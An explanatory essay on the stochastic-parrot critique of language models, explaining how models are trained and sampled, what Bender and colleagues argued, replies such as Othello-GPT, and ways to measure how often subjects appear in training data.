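# The stochastic-parrot critique and the quality of language-model output where training material is scarce or poor

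## How language models are trained and how they produce text

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it then produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to what is already there. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together word sequences from the training data without reference to meaning. Many people infer from the phrase that a model's output can only be as good as its training examples, and so must be poor on subjects where examples are rare or mostly bad. Whether they are right depends partly on what the training rewards, and current models go through several kinds of training, only some of which consist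 of imitating text.

### Predicting the next token

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Common words are kept whole, rarer words are broken into fragments, and punctuation marks are separate tokens. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest has 64,256, so it needs more tokens for the same text. Models take in tokens rather than letters, but they still learn spelling. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell a thousand single-token words, and both got more than 99% right.

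At each point in a training text, the model takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program then looks up which token actually came next. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that actual token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *t* | tokens 1 to *t*−1)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and the bar means "given". With natural logarithms, the loss for a token is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that lowers the loss.

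Suppose the words "the coffee was" occur ten times in the training data, followed six times by "hot", three times by "cold" and once by "free". A model that gives each of the three words a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10. A model that gives "hot" 0.9 and the others 0.05 each does worse, at 1.26. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give the lowest possible loss, 0.90. Minimising the loss thus pushes the model towards the frequencies in its data. The formula doesn't measure truth or quality, so if six writers in ten get a fact wrong in the same way, the lowest loss comes from giving their version a probability of 0.6.

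However, the relevant frequencies are those for the given context. After "She burned her tongue. The coffee was", the word "hot" follows far more often than six times in ten, and a model with a low loss has to reflect that. As the preceding text gets longer, the frequencies become more specific, until the training text contains no matching examples to count. A vocabulary of 250,624 tokens allows about 10^54 possible sequences of ten tokens, while most models in the K2-Horizon family trained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10^13. Nearly every long passage is therefore new, and the model has to estimate the probabilities from patterns that the passage shares with other texts. Much of the disagreement over the stochastic-parrot critique is about how good those estimates are when there are few such texts.

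McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain a bias towards common wordings in language models' output. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output), where the second factor is how common the output is in general. On a task with exactly one right answer, the first factor alone should determine the output. But a trained model's estimates are never perfect, so several candidates remain possible, and the second factor favours the more common ones. The equation describes the problem the model has to solve, and McCoy and colleagues do not suggest that the model carries out the two steps separately.

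### Choosing a token: sampling and temperature

A trained model supplies probabilities, and some rule has to turn them into text. The usual rule is sampling: a program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw keeps to the favourites. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the coffee example this gives:

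| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 60% | 73% | 99.9% |
| cold | 30% | 23% | 0.1% |
| free | 10% | 4% | almost 0% |

At temperature 1, a perfect imitator would match the proportions in its training data, writing "free" one time in ten. Near 0, it would write "hot" almost every time. A low temperature therefore favors the most common continuation, which helps if most writers were right and hurts if most made the same mistake.

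Researchers choose different temperatures for different purposes. McCoy and colleagues ran their tests at 0. In *Olmo 3*, a technical report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested their models at 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. That rule would remove "free" in the coffee example. During reinforcement learning, they sampled at 1 without this cut-off.

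### The stages of training

Olmo 3 is a convenient model for following the training stages because its developers released the data and code for each one. It is no longer among the strongest models, but newer open models are trained in much the same stages on more data.

To build their training data, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and the team left out low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times. The final mix was 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% program code, with mathematics making up most of the rest.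 Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04%.

Developers prepare the training data before the model learns anything, and this stage determines what the model will imitate. After filtering, the frequencies in the data no longer match those of the internet (how filtering affects quality is a question for the subjects where most examples are bad). People don't write all of the data either. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens for *K2-Horizon* were synthetic, meaning that the developers generated them with software, largely other language models.

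In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next token, as in the coffee example. Olmo 3 did this on 5.9 trillion tokens. This stage is pure imitation of text. It takes over 90% of the computing and supplies most of the model's knowledge. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used 20 trillion tokens in two phases, the first 15 trillion chosen for variety and the last 5 trillion for quality.

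Many developers now add a shorter phase called midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as a phase between pretraining and the later stages. The loss function stays the same, but the data is better. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens of selected web text, worked mathematics, code, questions with answers, and examples of step-by-step reasoning. During this phase, the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, went from 23.5 to 59.8 on the team's mathematics tests, using less than 2% of its training tokens. Some of that gain probably reflects practice for the test, since the developers generated part of the new material from the training questions of a benchmark that they also used for scoring. Even so, the result suggests that a small share of the training text can have a large effect.

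Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce a second question, as if continuing an exam paper.

**Instruction tuning.** Developers next train the base model on examples of requests with good responses. Olmo 3's reasoning version, which writes out its working before it answers, trained on about 2.25 million of them. The method is still next-token prediction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), for instance, tuned its models on 200,000 conversations and computed the loss only on the assistant's side, so that the models learned to write replies and not users' questions. The model is still imitating text, but a much narrower kind. Other language models wrote most of the responses in Olmo 3's examples, and for some kinds of task the team kept only those that passed a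 check, such as running the code.

**Training on preferences.** In the original form of this stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces its use for following instructions to OpenAI's InstructGPT, and ChatGPT brought the result to the general public in November 2022. The method is still in use, and NVIDIA published scoring models for it alongside both *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. At this stage the model is trained to produce answers that the scoring model predicts people will like, rather than to copy a text, and those answers need not be true.

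Ettinger and colleagues used a variant that needs no scoring model and, in this case, no human judges. They assembled 200,000 prompts, each with one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model of the same family, and trained Olmo 3 to make the strong model's answer more probable relative to the weaker model's. They used pairs because Olmo 3 got worse when they simply continued instruction tuning on the strong model's answers, which they took as a sign that they were "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". The same kind of answers became useful again when paired with worse ones. After this stage, the larger model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 70.7, although its score on one test of following precise instructions fell by about three points.

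**Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.** In the last stage the model trains on its own attempts. Olmo 3's developers collected about 105,000 prompts. For each one the model writes a group of answers, and a program called a verifier scores them. In mathematics the verifier compares the final result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code it runs tests, and for instructions it checks each requirement in turn. The training then compares every answer with its group:

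advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward of the group

Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the team dropped such groups.

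At this stage, the model has no example text to copy, and a correct solution earns the same reward even if no person would have written it. But its attempts all start from what it learned in earlier stages, and researchers disagree about how far the reward can take it beyond that. The rewards also do not always come from a test. Ettinger and colleagues had no test for ordinary conversation, so they had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 1.

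Other developers arrange the later stages differently. The K2-Horizon team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its largest model, each in a different field, and merged them into one. Finally, it returned to imitation, training the merged model on demonstrations to fix the remaining weaknesses.

In 2023 McCoy and colleagues conjectured that next-word prediction shapes a model's basic nature more than instruction tuning does, since it is by far the longer phase. It is still the longer phase. Pretraining and midtraining took about 47 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for the first version of their larger reasoning model. But they later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, on fewer processors, and the model's scores were still rising when they stopped.

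### Prompts, documents and tools

After training, the developer normally freezes the parameters, so any information specific to a request has to come through the prompt. The prompt is all the text that the model has to continue: the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, and any added documents. Searching for documents and adding them to the prompt is called retrieval, and it allows the model to answer from them instead of relying on what it learned in training. Olmo 3 can take in about 65,000 tokens at once, and Nemotron 3 Ultra a million. The model still predicts the next token, with probabilities that depend on the prompt, but it is no longer being trained through imitation or rewards.

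The model's own output also becomes part of that context. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before its answer. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the average response was 14,628 tokens long. Each new prediction depends on the earlier steps, including any mistakes, because the model cannot delete a token it has produced and can only correct it later in the text.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a program that executes code. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes an agent that controls a robot. Its prompt contains a manual of the available commands, the task, the robot's starting position and the first camera images. The model reasons in text and writes Python code. The system runs the code and adds the results to the context, including any new images the code requested, and the model continues from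 there. The researchers trained a small open model to do this using rewards, without demonstrations. In each round of training, the model attempted 16 tasks eight times each.

A tool's output need not resemble anything in the training data. A model that looks up this morning's exchange rate, or runs a calculation that nobody has run before, can give a correct figure that appears in none of its training texts, though it still writes the figure by predicting one token at a time.

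## What the critique says and what it predicts about quality

The stochastic-parrot critique comes from two papers, and the quality of a model's answers is a side issue in both. In the first, published in 2020, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, made an argument about meaning. The second, from 2021, reused that argument in a few paragraphs of a longer case against building ever larger models. Most of the claims about output quality now attached to the phrase came later, from other people.

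### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding, Bender and Koller separate form from meaning. Form is the part of language that a reader or listener can observe, such as letters or sounds. They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker may want to get across. The relation M pairs expressions with the intents they can convey, such as the words "it's raining" with the intent to tell someone about the weather. By this definition, intents are always about something outside language. A language model's training data contains expressions but not intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn M from any amount of text.

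They illustrate this with a story. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander invents a catapult for coconuts, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it worked and how to improve it. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, and can only send the kind of reply that usually follows such messages. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, describe the difficulty as one of identifying objects, since the octopus may use the word "coconut" perfectly and still be unable to pick one out.

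The idea is older than language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects it to two earlier examples in which every symbol leads only to more symbols. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and in 1990 Stevan Harnad made a comparison with learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some meaning if its text came with "grounding data of some kind", as the critic SE Gyges points out in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*. One of their examples was Java code with unit tests, small programs that check whether other code does what it should. This exception matters for current models because reinforcement learning with checkable rewards supplies data of that kind on a large scale.

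They also made one remark about output, that a neural network's representations were insufficient for correctly building a coconut catapult. This is close to a prediction that models will fail at requests unlike anything in their training data.

### The 2021 paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) whether language models could be too big. At the time, the largest had 1.6 trillion parameters, and GPT-3 had been trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Their concerns included energy use, cost, undocumented data, misdirected research and readers mistaking synthetic text for something a person had thought about and written.

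The parrot metaphor concerns the last of these worries. When people read a text, they build a partial picture of the writer and of what the writer meant. They do the same with a model's text, although nobody meant anything by it, so they supply part of its coherence themselves. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

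"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claims that language models succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating form. As evidence, it cites experiments on models of the BERT generation, from around 2019, in which researchers removed accidental cues from test questions and found that the models had been relying on them.

The paper's section on data has more to do with quality. Bender and colleagues argue that size alone doesn't make a dataset representative, because each step in collecting it favours the same people.

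Internet users are younger than the general population and more likely to live in rich countries. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off these sites, and in several cases Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who sent them.

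Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, are more likely to find pages with many links. They may well miss the blogs with few links where some older adults in the US and UK discuss age discrimination.

GPT-3's developers kept the web pages that most resembled GPT-2's data, Wikipedia and a collection of books. This removed much unintelligible text, but nobody measured what else it removed. Another large dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. Some of those words are ordinary vocabulary on sites by and for gay people. Newer models such as Olmo 3 depend on filtering just as heavily.

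Training data also goes out of date. Activists often try to change how people talk about a subject, but a model trained on a fixed collection of text keeps the older wording. Bender and colleagues call this risk "value-lock".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" predicts that models will "reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input". This resembles the idea that bad examples produce bad output, but it concerns viewpoints and stereotypes, so it implies wrong answers only on subjects where the overrepresented view is also mistaken. The paper makes no comparable prediction about rare subjects, and it cites a result that points the other way. For four languages with little text, a model trained on 104 languages at once did better at labelling names and grammar than models trained on a similar amount of text in one language. The paper also recommends collecting less data and choosing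 it more carefully, which would make little sense if quality depended mainly on the number of examples.

### What the authors say now

Bender's recent summaries of the 2021 paper are still about risks. Her slides for a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), list environmental and financial costs, undocumented datasets full of dominant viewpoints, and synthetic text that misleads people or reproduces oppression. In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she calls the phrase "stochastic parrots" a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis.

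Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, narrows the critique's scope in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), where she applies the phrase to language models and not to "AI". She explains that the phrase was meant to name a logical error: people associate fluent language with intelligence, and conclude that a fluent program is intelligent. Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. The distinction between language models and "AI" matters in practice for agents, whose tools supply results that the language model didn't write.

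Bender has occasionally talked about correctness. In November 2024, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* in the student newspaper The Student Life. She compared a model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She did not expect retrieval to help, since "paper mache of good data is still paper mache".

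Taken literally, the comparison with the toy is wrong, because no random device could match GPT-4's near-perfect score on McCoy and colleagues' spelling test. A more charitable reading is that pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, so true answers are a by-product. That is right about pretraining, but it could describe a model that is 99% accurate on one subject and 10% accurate on another, and users can't tell from it which subjects are which.

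Others have treated the phrase as a judgment of what language models can do. The writer Dan Kagan-Kans complains that because of the parrot idea, many people on the left consider fundamental questions about AI's capabilities "settled". The critic Eryk Salvaggio, who defends the 2021 paper, quotes him in the Cybernetic Forests essay *On Flocks* and replies that the paper was never "an indictment of what the system could do". *Stop saying LLM* (2025) calls the stochastic parrot a "thesis" and the dominant critical framework for evaluating large language models.

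Other people have inferred from the stochastic-parrot description that output must be poor where training examples are rare or bad. Apart from the remark about the catapult, the closest Bender and her co-authors came to predicting this was their forecast about bias. A model that writes well on an obscure subject therefore doesn't refute the 2021 paper, and the paper alone doesn't justify expecting it to write badly.

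### Replies that concern only understanding

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the field "remains deeply divided" on whether language models understand anything. Much of that argument does not depend on how good a model's answers are.

Piantadosi and Hill argue against the assumption that words get their meaning from the objects they refer to. "Justice" refers to no object, and "perpetual motion machine" refers to something that can't exist, yet both mean something. Their main example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or, for intelligent ants, consist of a scent. Nobody has thought of all these cases, but people who know the word know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this network of relations a word's conceptual role. When credit cards appeared, everyone could tell at once that a card would buy stamps.

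If meaning is conceptual role, text contains a good deal of it, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill cite a finding that a model trained only on text had largely recovered which colours lie close to which. They accept that models lack some of what people know. The octopus does not know what a coconut looks like, but people before modern chemistry did not know that water is H₂O and still meant something by "water". Piantadosi and Hill also hold that nobody can tell what a system means from its training data or objective alone, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

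The dispute is over whether meaning requires a connection to things outside language. Piantadosi and Hill say that Bender and Koller assume it does without showing it. Gyges similarly calls the argument circular, because if intents must concern something outside language and a model trains only on language, the conclusion follows from the definitions and no observation could refute it. This objection seems logically right to me, and it fits Bender's own statement that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is not an empirical hypothesis. If so, the argument can't predict which answers will be wrong.

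Gyges also cites a 2024 finding that networks trained on text and networks trained on images develop similar internal representations, and that these become more similar as the networks grow. This is some evidence that text carries information about the world, though similar representations don't guarantee accurate answers. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in defining language as the totality of texts, with frequency as its organising principle. On that view, a system that tracks frequencies has learned language but nothing else, which is why it states falsehoods.

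An example from Salvaggio (2026) shows that a model's usefulness can be a separate question from whether it understands meaning. A model with access to live railway data can report whether a train has left. Salvaggio grants that this may make the model more useful, but thinks it changes little about meaning, since the data reaches the model as more text. A passenger trying to catch the train needs the report to be accurate, whether or not the model understands it.

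### Replies that bear on output

Other replies concern what a model can do with a request unlike its training examples. The best-known experiment is Othello-GPT, described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, written as names of squares, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to continue games with almost no illegal moves. They then trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity, and used them to identify which squares held which pieces. When they altered the activity to match a different board position, the model proposed moves that were legal in that position.

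Another of their tests is more relevant to output quality. They chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, nearly a quarter of all possible games. The retrained model still made almost no illegal moves, so it can't have been relying on stored sequences. But Othello has a few exact rules, the model trained on millions of games, and the test measured only whether moves were legal, not whether they were good. It shows that a model can learn a rule from examples and apply it to cases for which it has no examples, but not how often this happens in subjects with less exact rules.

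Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. Before the model wrote the first word of that line, its internal activity represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Piantadosi and Hill had considered some implicit planning "probable" in 2022. The result counts against the word "haphazardly" in the 2021 definition, and it shows that a model trained to predict one token at a time can prepare for later ones. It is less relevant to scarce or poor training material, since rhyming verse is common.

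A more direct answer to the catapult remark is that models trained only on text do answer practical questions of this sort. Gyges gives the example of separating an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. An early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained on text alone, was asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and laying the laptop on top. The octopus was supposed to be unable to give this kind of answer. But this is only one answer, and the model's training data is secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how close the nearest training example was.

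*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the parrot metaphor no longer adequately describes reasoning models because they, unlike parrots, gain information from their own output. This could matter a great deal for rare problems, where a model may have seen no example of the whole problem but many examples of each step. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) used tasks in invented languages and reports that even base models can follow a rule when familiar wording favors a different answer.

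Post-training also weakens the link between pretraining examples and output. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that base models are poor conversationalists despite their enormous latent knowledge, and that the public ignored GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT, its fine-tuned successor. A model's default output can therefore be much worse than what its pretraining makes possible.

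### Three predictions

"Output can only be as good as the training examples" combines three claims. Each has a weak form, which describes a tendency, and a strong form, which sets a limit.

| Prediction | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Output tends to be worse where the training data holds fewer examples | Where examples are few, output cannot be good |
| Majority | Output tends to be worse where a larger share of the examples is bad | Where most examples are bad, output cannot be good, however many there are |
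| Ceiling | Output is seldom better than the best training examples | Output cannot be better than the best training examples |

The predictions can differ for the same subject. If the training data holds thirty careful papers on an obscure branch of mathematics, the scarcity prediction implies that a model will do badly there, while the majority prediction gives no reason to expect trouble. There are probably millions of cover letters, most of them dull, so for those only the majority prediction implies poor output. The ceiling prediction applies even where examples are plentiful and excellent.

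None of the three strong predictions follows from the definition of a stochastic parrot without a further assumption. The scarcity prediction requires that a model can learn about a subject only from texts on that subject, and Othello-GPT is a small counterexample to this assumption. The majority prediction requires that a model follows the overall proportions in its data, regardless of the prompt or how the program picks the answer. The ceiling prediction requires that training consists only of imitation and that combining examples can't produce a better answer than copying one.

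The strong and weak forms of the scarcity prediction also need different evidence. A single good answer on a subject that really is rare refutes the strong form, but the weak form could still hold across thousands of other subjects. A clear correlation between rarity and error supports the weak form, but it does not show how much a better prompt or a retrieved document might help.

### A cue that picks out good examples

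The majority prediction can fail even for a perfect imitator that understands nothing. Imagine that the training data contains 1,000 programs for storing passwords, and that only 100 of them, or 10%, are secure. A comment naming a current security standard appears in 45% of the secure programs and 5% of the insecure ones. That makes 45 secure programs with the comment and 45 insecure ones. By Bayes' rule:

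P(good | cue) = (0.10 × 0.45) / (0.10 × 0.45 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.045 / 0.090 = 0.50

When the prompt gives no information about the comment, the imitator writes a secure program 10% of the time. This rises to 50% if the prompt contains the comment and falls to 6% (55 in 910) if the prompt shows that the comment is missing.

A second cue, equally informative and independent of the first, would raise the chance of a secure program from 50% to 90%. But only about 22 of the 1,000 programs would contain both cues, so a real model would have few examples of the combination to learn from. Cues can also become less informative. If careless programmers copied the comment until it appeared in 20% of insecure programs, the chance of a secure program would fall from 50% to 20%.

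The arithmetic shows that most examples can be bad without most output being bad. Experiments on prompt wording are needed to test whether real models respond this strongly to real cues. A cue only steers the imitator towards good programs already in the data, so this example does not affect the ceiling prediction.

### Right answers that agree and wrong answers that don't

How often a program is right also depends on how it picks its answer. Suppose 40% of the answers to a question in the training data are right and identical, and the other 60% are split among twelve different wrong answers at 5% each. A program that imitates this data perfectly is right 40% of the time if it samples at temperature 1, and always right if it picks the most probable answer. If the wrong answers were all the same, picking the most probable answer would make it always wrong.

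| Chance of a right answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve different errors, 5% each | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| One shared error, 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

So the right answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong answer, even if most of the examples are wrong. People who slip in a long calculation tend to get different wrong numbers, whereas people who repeat a popular myth all give the same wrong answer. Both rows have 60% bad examples, so anyone applying the majority prediction also has to check whether the bad examples give the same wrong answer.

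This example also affects the ceiling prediction. Suppose many writers each answer 100 questions and get 40 right. For each question, 40% of the writers give the correct answer, and the mistakes are scattered as before. A model that gives the most probable answer to each question scores 100, higher than any of the writers, although every one of its answers was already in the data. Researchers have also produced this effect with chess games.

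The calculation treats each answer as a single unit, but a real program picks one token at a time. It may choose a wrong answer with one fixed wording over a right answer with many possible wordings. The method hardly applies to essays, because good essays on the same question don't agree word for word, and the most probable sentence is often the most conventional one.

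## Measuring what the training data holds and testing the prediction fairly

To test the scarcity and majority predictions on a real subject, a researcher needs to know how many texts about that subject were in the model's training data and how many of those were bad. Anyone can search the training data of a few open models. The training data of most commercial models is secret, so researchers have to estimate both numbers.

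### Searching open training data

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) sorts the text in advance, because reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. It lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. In a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more compressed index and has made 46 terabytes of text searchable, including three web crawls from early 2025.

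Counts are easy to misread when datasets differ in size. "University of Washington" occurs 2.3 million times in the dataset RedPajama, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, and 3.2 million times in DCLM, according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page. DCLM is about three times as large, so the phrase is more than twice as frequent in RedPajama. Searches for two terms together are less reliable. By default, infini-gram counts only pairs within 100 tokens of each other, and it estimates from a random subset when a term has more than 50,000 matches. A search for "birds AND oil" can therefore return zero.

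A phrase count also misses texts that use another name for the same person or thing. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked the open model Pythia-12B for David Guetta's occupation, and it correctly answered "DJ". When they used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". In a preliminary test of the same model, 23.7% of such question pairs produced one right and one wrong answer. Across the models whose training data they could search, accuracy was related both to how often the particular name occurred and to how often the person or thing occurred under any name, so both counts are useful.

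*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a looser search that allows for replaced, added or missing words. It finds rewordings but also rates "gold medal" and "bronze medals" as fairly similar (0.62, where 1 is identical), so someone still has to read the matches.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's output instead. The tool finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those with the most unusual combinations of tokens, and shows up to ten source documents for each. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In one example, the model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, and the tool found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the post-training data. The model could have learned the step there, but the match doesn't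 prove that it did. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

Short matches are common in human writing too. The infini-gram team compared human-written text with a dataset from which they had removed overlapping documents. At a typical point in the text, the previous six tokens also appeared in the dataset in the same order. The absence of a match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that *OLMoTrace* often fails to find the source of a code snippet longer than 15 tokens if the variables have different names.

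### Estimates for closed models

Researchers can't inspect the training data of closed models, so they use public counts that should rise and fall with how often something appears in that data. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, used a paper's citation count to estimate how often its title and authors appear in training data. In a check of 6,048 papers, those with more citations had, on average, more Google results and more matches in two open datasets.

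An estimate for a single paper is less reliable than an average over hundreds of papers, and it can be badly wrong. One paper with no citations had 49.3 million Google results because its short title, "Is this tragic or comic", matches unrelated pages. Citations are also least informative where scarcity matters most. Papers with up to four citations had average counts near zero in the open datasets, and 36.9% of the 1.92 million papers that Zhong and colleagues collected had two citations or fewer.

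Another problem with counting the scholarly works on a subject is that a catalogue can list works whose text is not public. OpenAlex's index includes words from full texts that readers may be unable to open, according to its *Get N-grams* page. Thirty papers behind a paywall may contribute only their abstracts to the training data.

Researchers usually estimate how much training data exists for a programming language by counting its public code repositories. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, counted the GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name and found 684,596 for Python and 11 for a language called Shakespeare. But repositories can range from a single short file to a million lines, and the count leaves out manuals and forum posts.

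None of these estimates reflects how developers filter the data, repeat parts of it and add synthetic text. A closed model may have trained on far more or far less text about a subject than the public web suggests. I trust these estimates to separate very common subjects from very rare ones, but not to rank two rare ones.

### Grading a sample of the texts

A researcher has to read some of the texts to judge how good they are. Infini-gram can return any match by its position in the sorted list, so the researcher can draw positions at random and fetch the matching documents. A document that contains the phrase ten times is ten times as likely to be drawn as one that contains it once, so it should get a tenth of the weight.

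Suppose a search finds 4,000 documents, and a researcher grades 100 of them. Forty turn out to be about something else, 48 are bad, and 12 are good. The dataset then holds roughly 2,400 texts on the subject, of which 480 are good. With only 100 graded, the true number of good texts could be anywhere from about 280 to 790. Now compare this with a smaller subject that has just as many good texts:

| | Texts on the subject | Good | Bad | Share good |
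|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject A | 2,400 | 480 | 1,920 | 20% |
| Subject B | 600 | 480 | 120 | 80% |

The scarcity prediction implies worse output on B, and the majority prediction implies worse output on A. If the output is about equally good on both, the number of good texts may matter more than the total number of texts or the share that are good. Comparing subjects by phrase counts alone would not distinguish these possibilities.

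The graders should write down their standards before they see the model's answers. They should also record which mistake each bad training text makes, because a mistake that many texts share is more likely to appear in the model's output than mistakes that vary from text to text.

A language model can do most of the grading if people check part of it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of documents from 0 to 3, and its ratings correlated at 0.73 with a human expert's. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used a model to spot reworded copies of test questions and compared its judgments with 190 human ones. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't copies, but on one benchmark it missed 30.4% of the cases where the test question was a special case of the training text. On a rare subject,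 the grading model may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model under test, so people should check its grades there in particular.

### Rare subjects may be harder

A model may do badly on a rare subject because the subject is difficult. One control is to give it the same task in a common form and a rare one. Sharma and Chopra set the same 80 programming problems in Python and in five rare languages, and the best models solved all of them in Python. The problems were therefore not too hard for those models, but the languages may have been, because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. Sharma and Chopra accept that a firm causal claim would require something like training models on varying amounts of an invented language of matched complexity.

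For factual questions, a researcher can put the relevant document into the prompt. *NanoKnow* (2026) did this with a small model whose training data is public. Accuracy rose steeply with how often the answer occurred in the training data when the model had no document, and more slowly when it had one. Since the relevant text was in the prompt, missing knowledge can't fully explain the remaining rise, so questions with rare answers are probably somewhat harder in other ways.

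Another control is to have people do the same items. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, built pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, for 67 grammar patterns. They made a version of each pattern with common words, one with rare words and one with very rare words, which occur about once in 6 to 63 million words. (The frequencies come from a general word list, not from the models' training data.)

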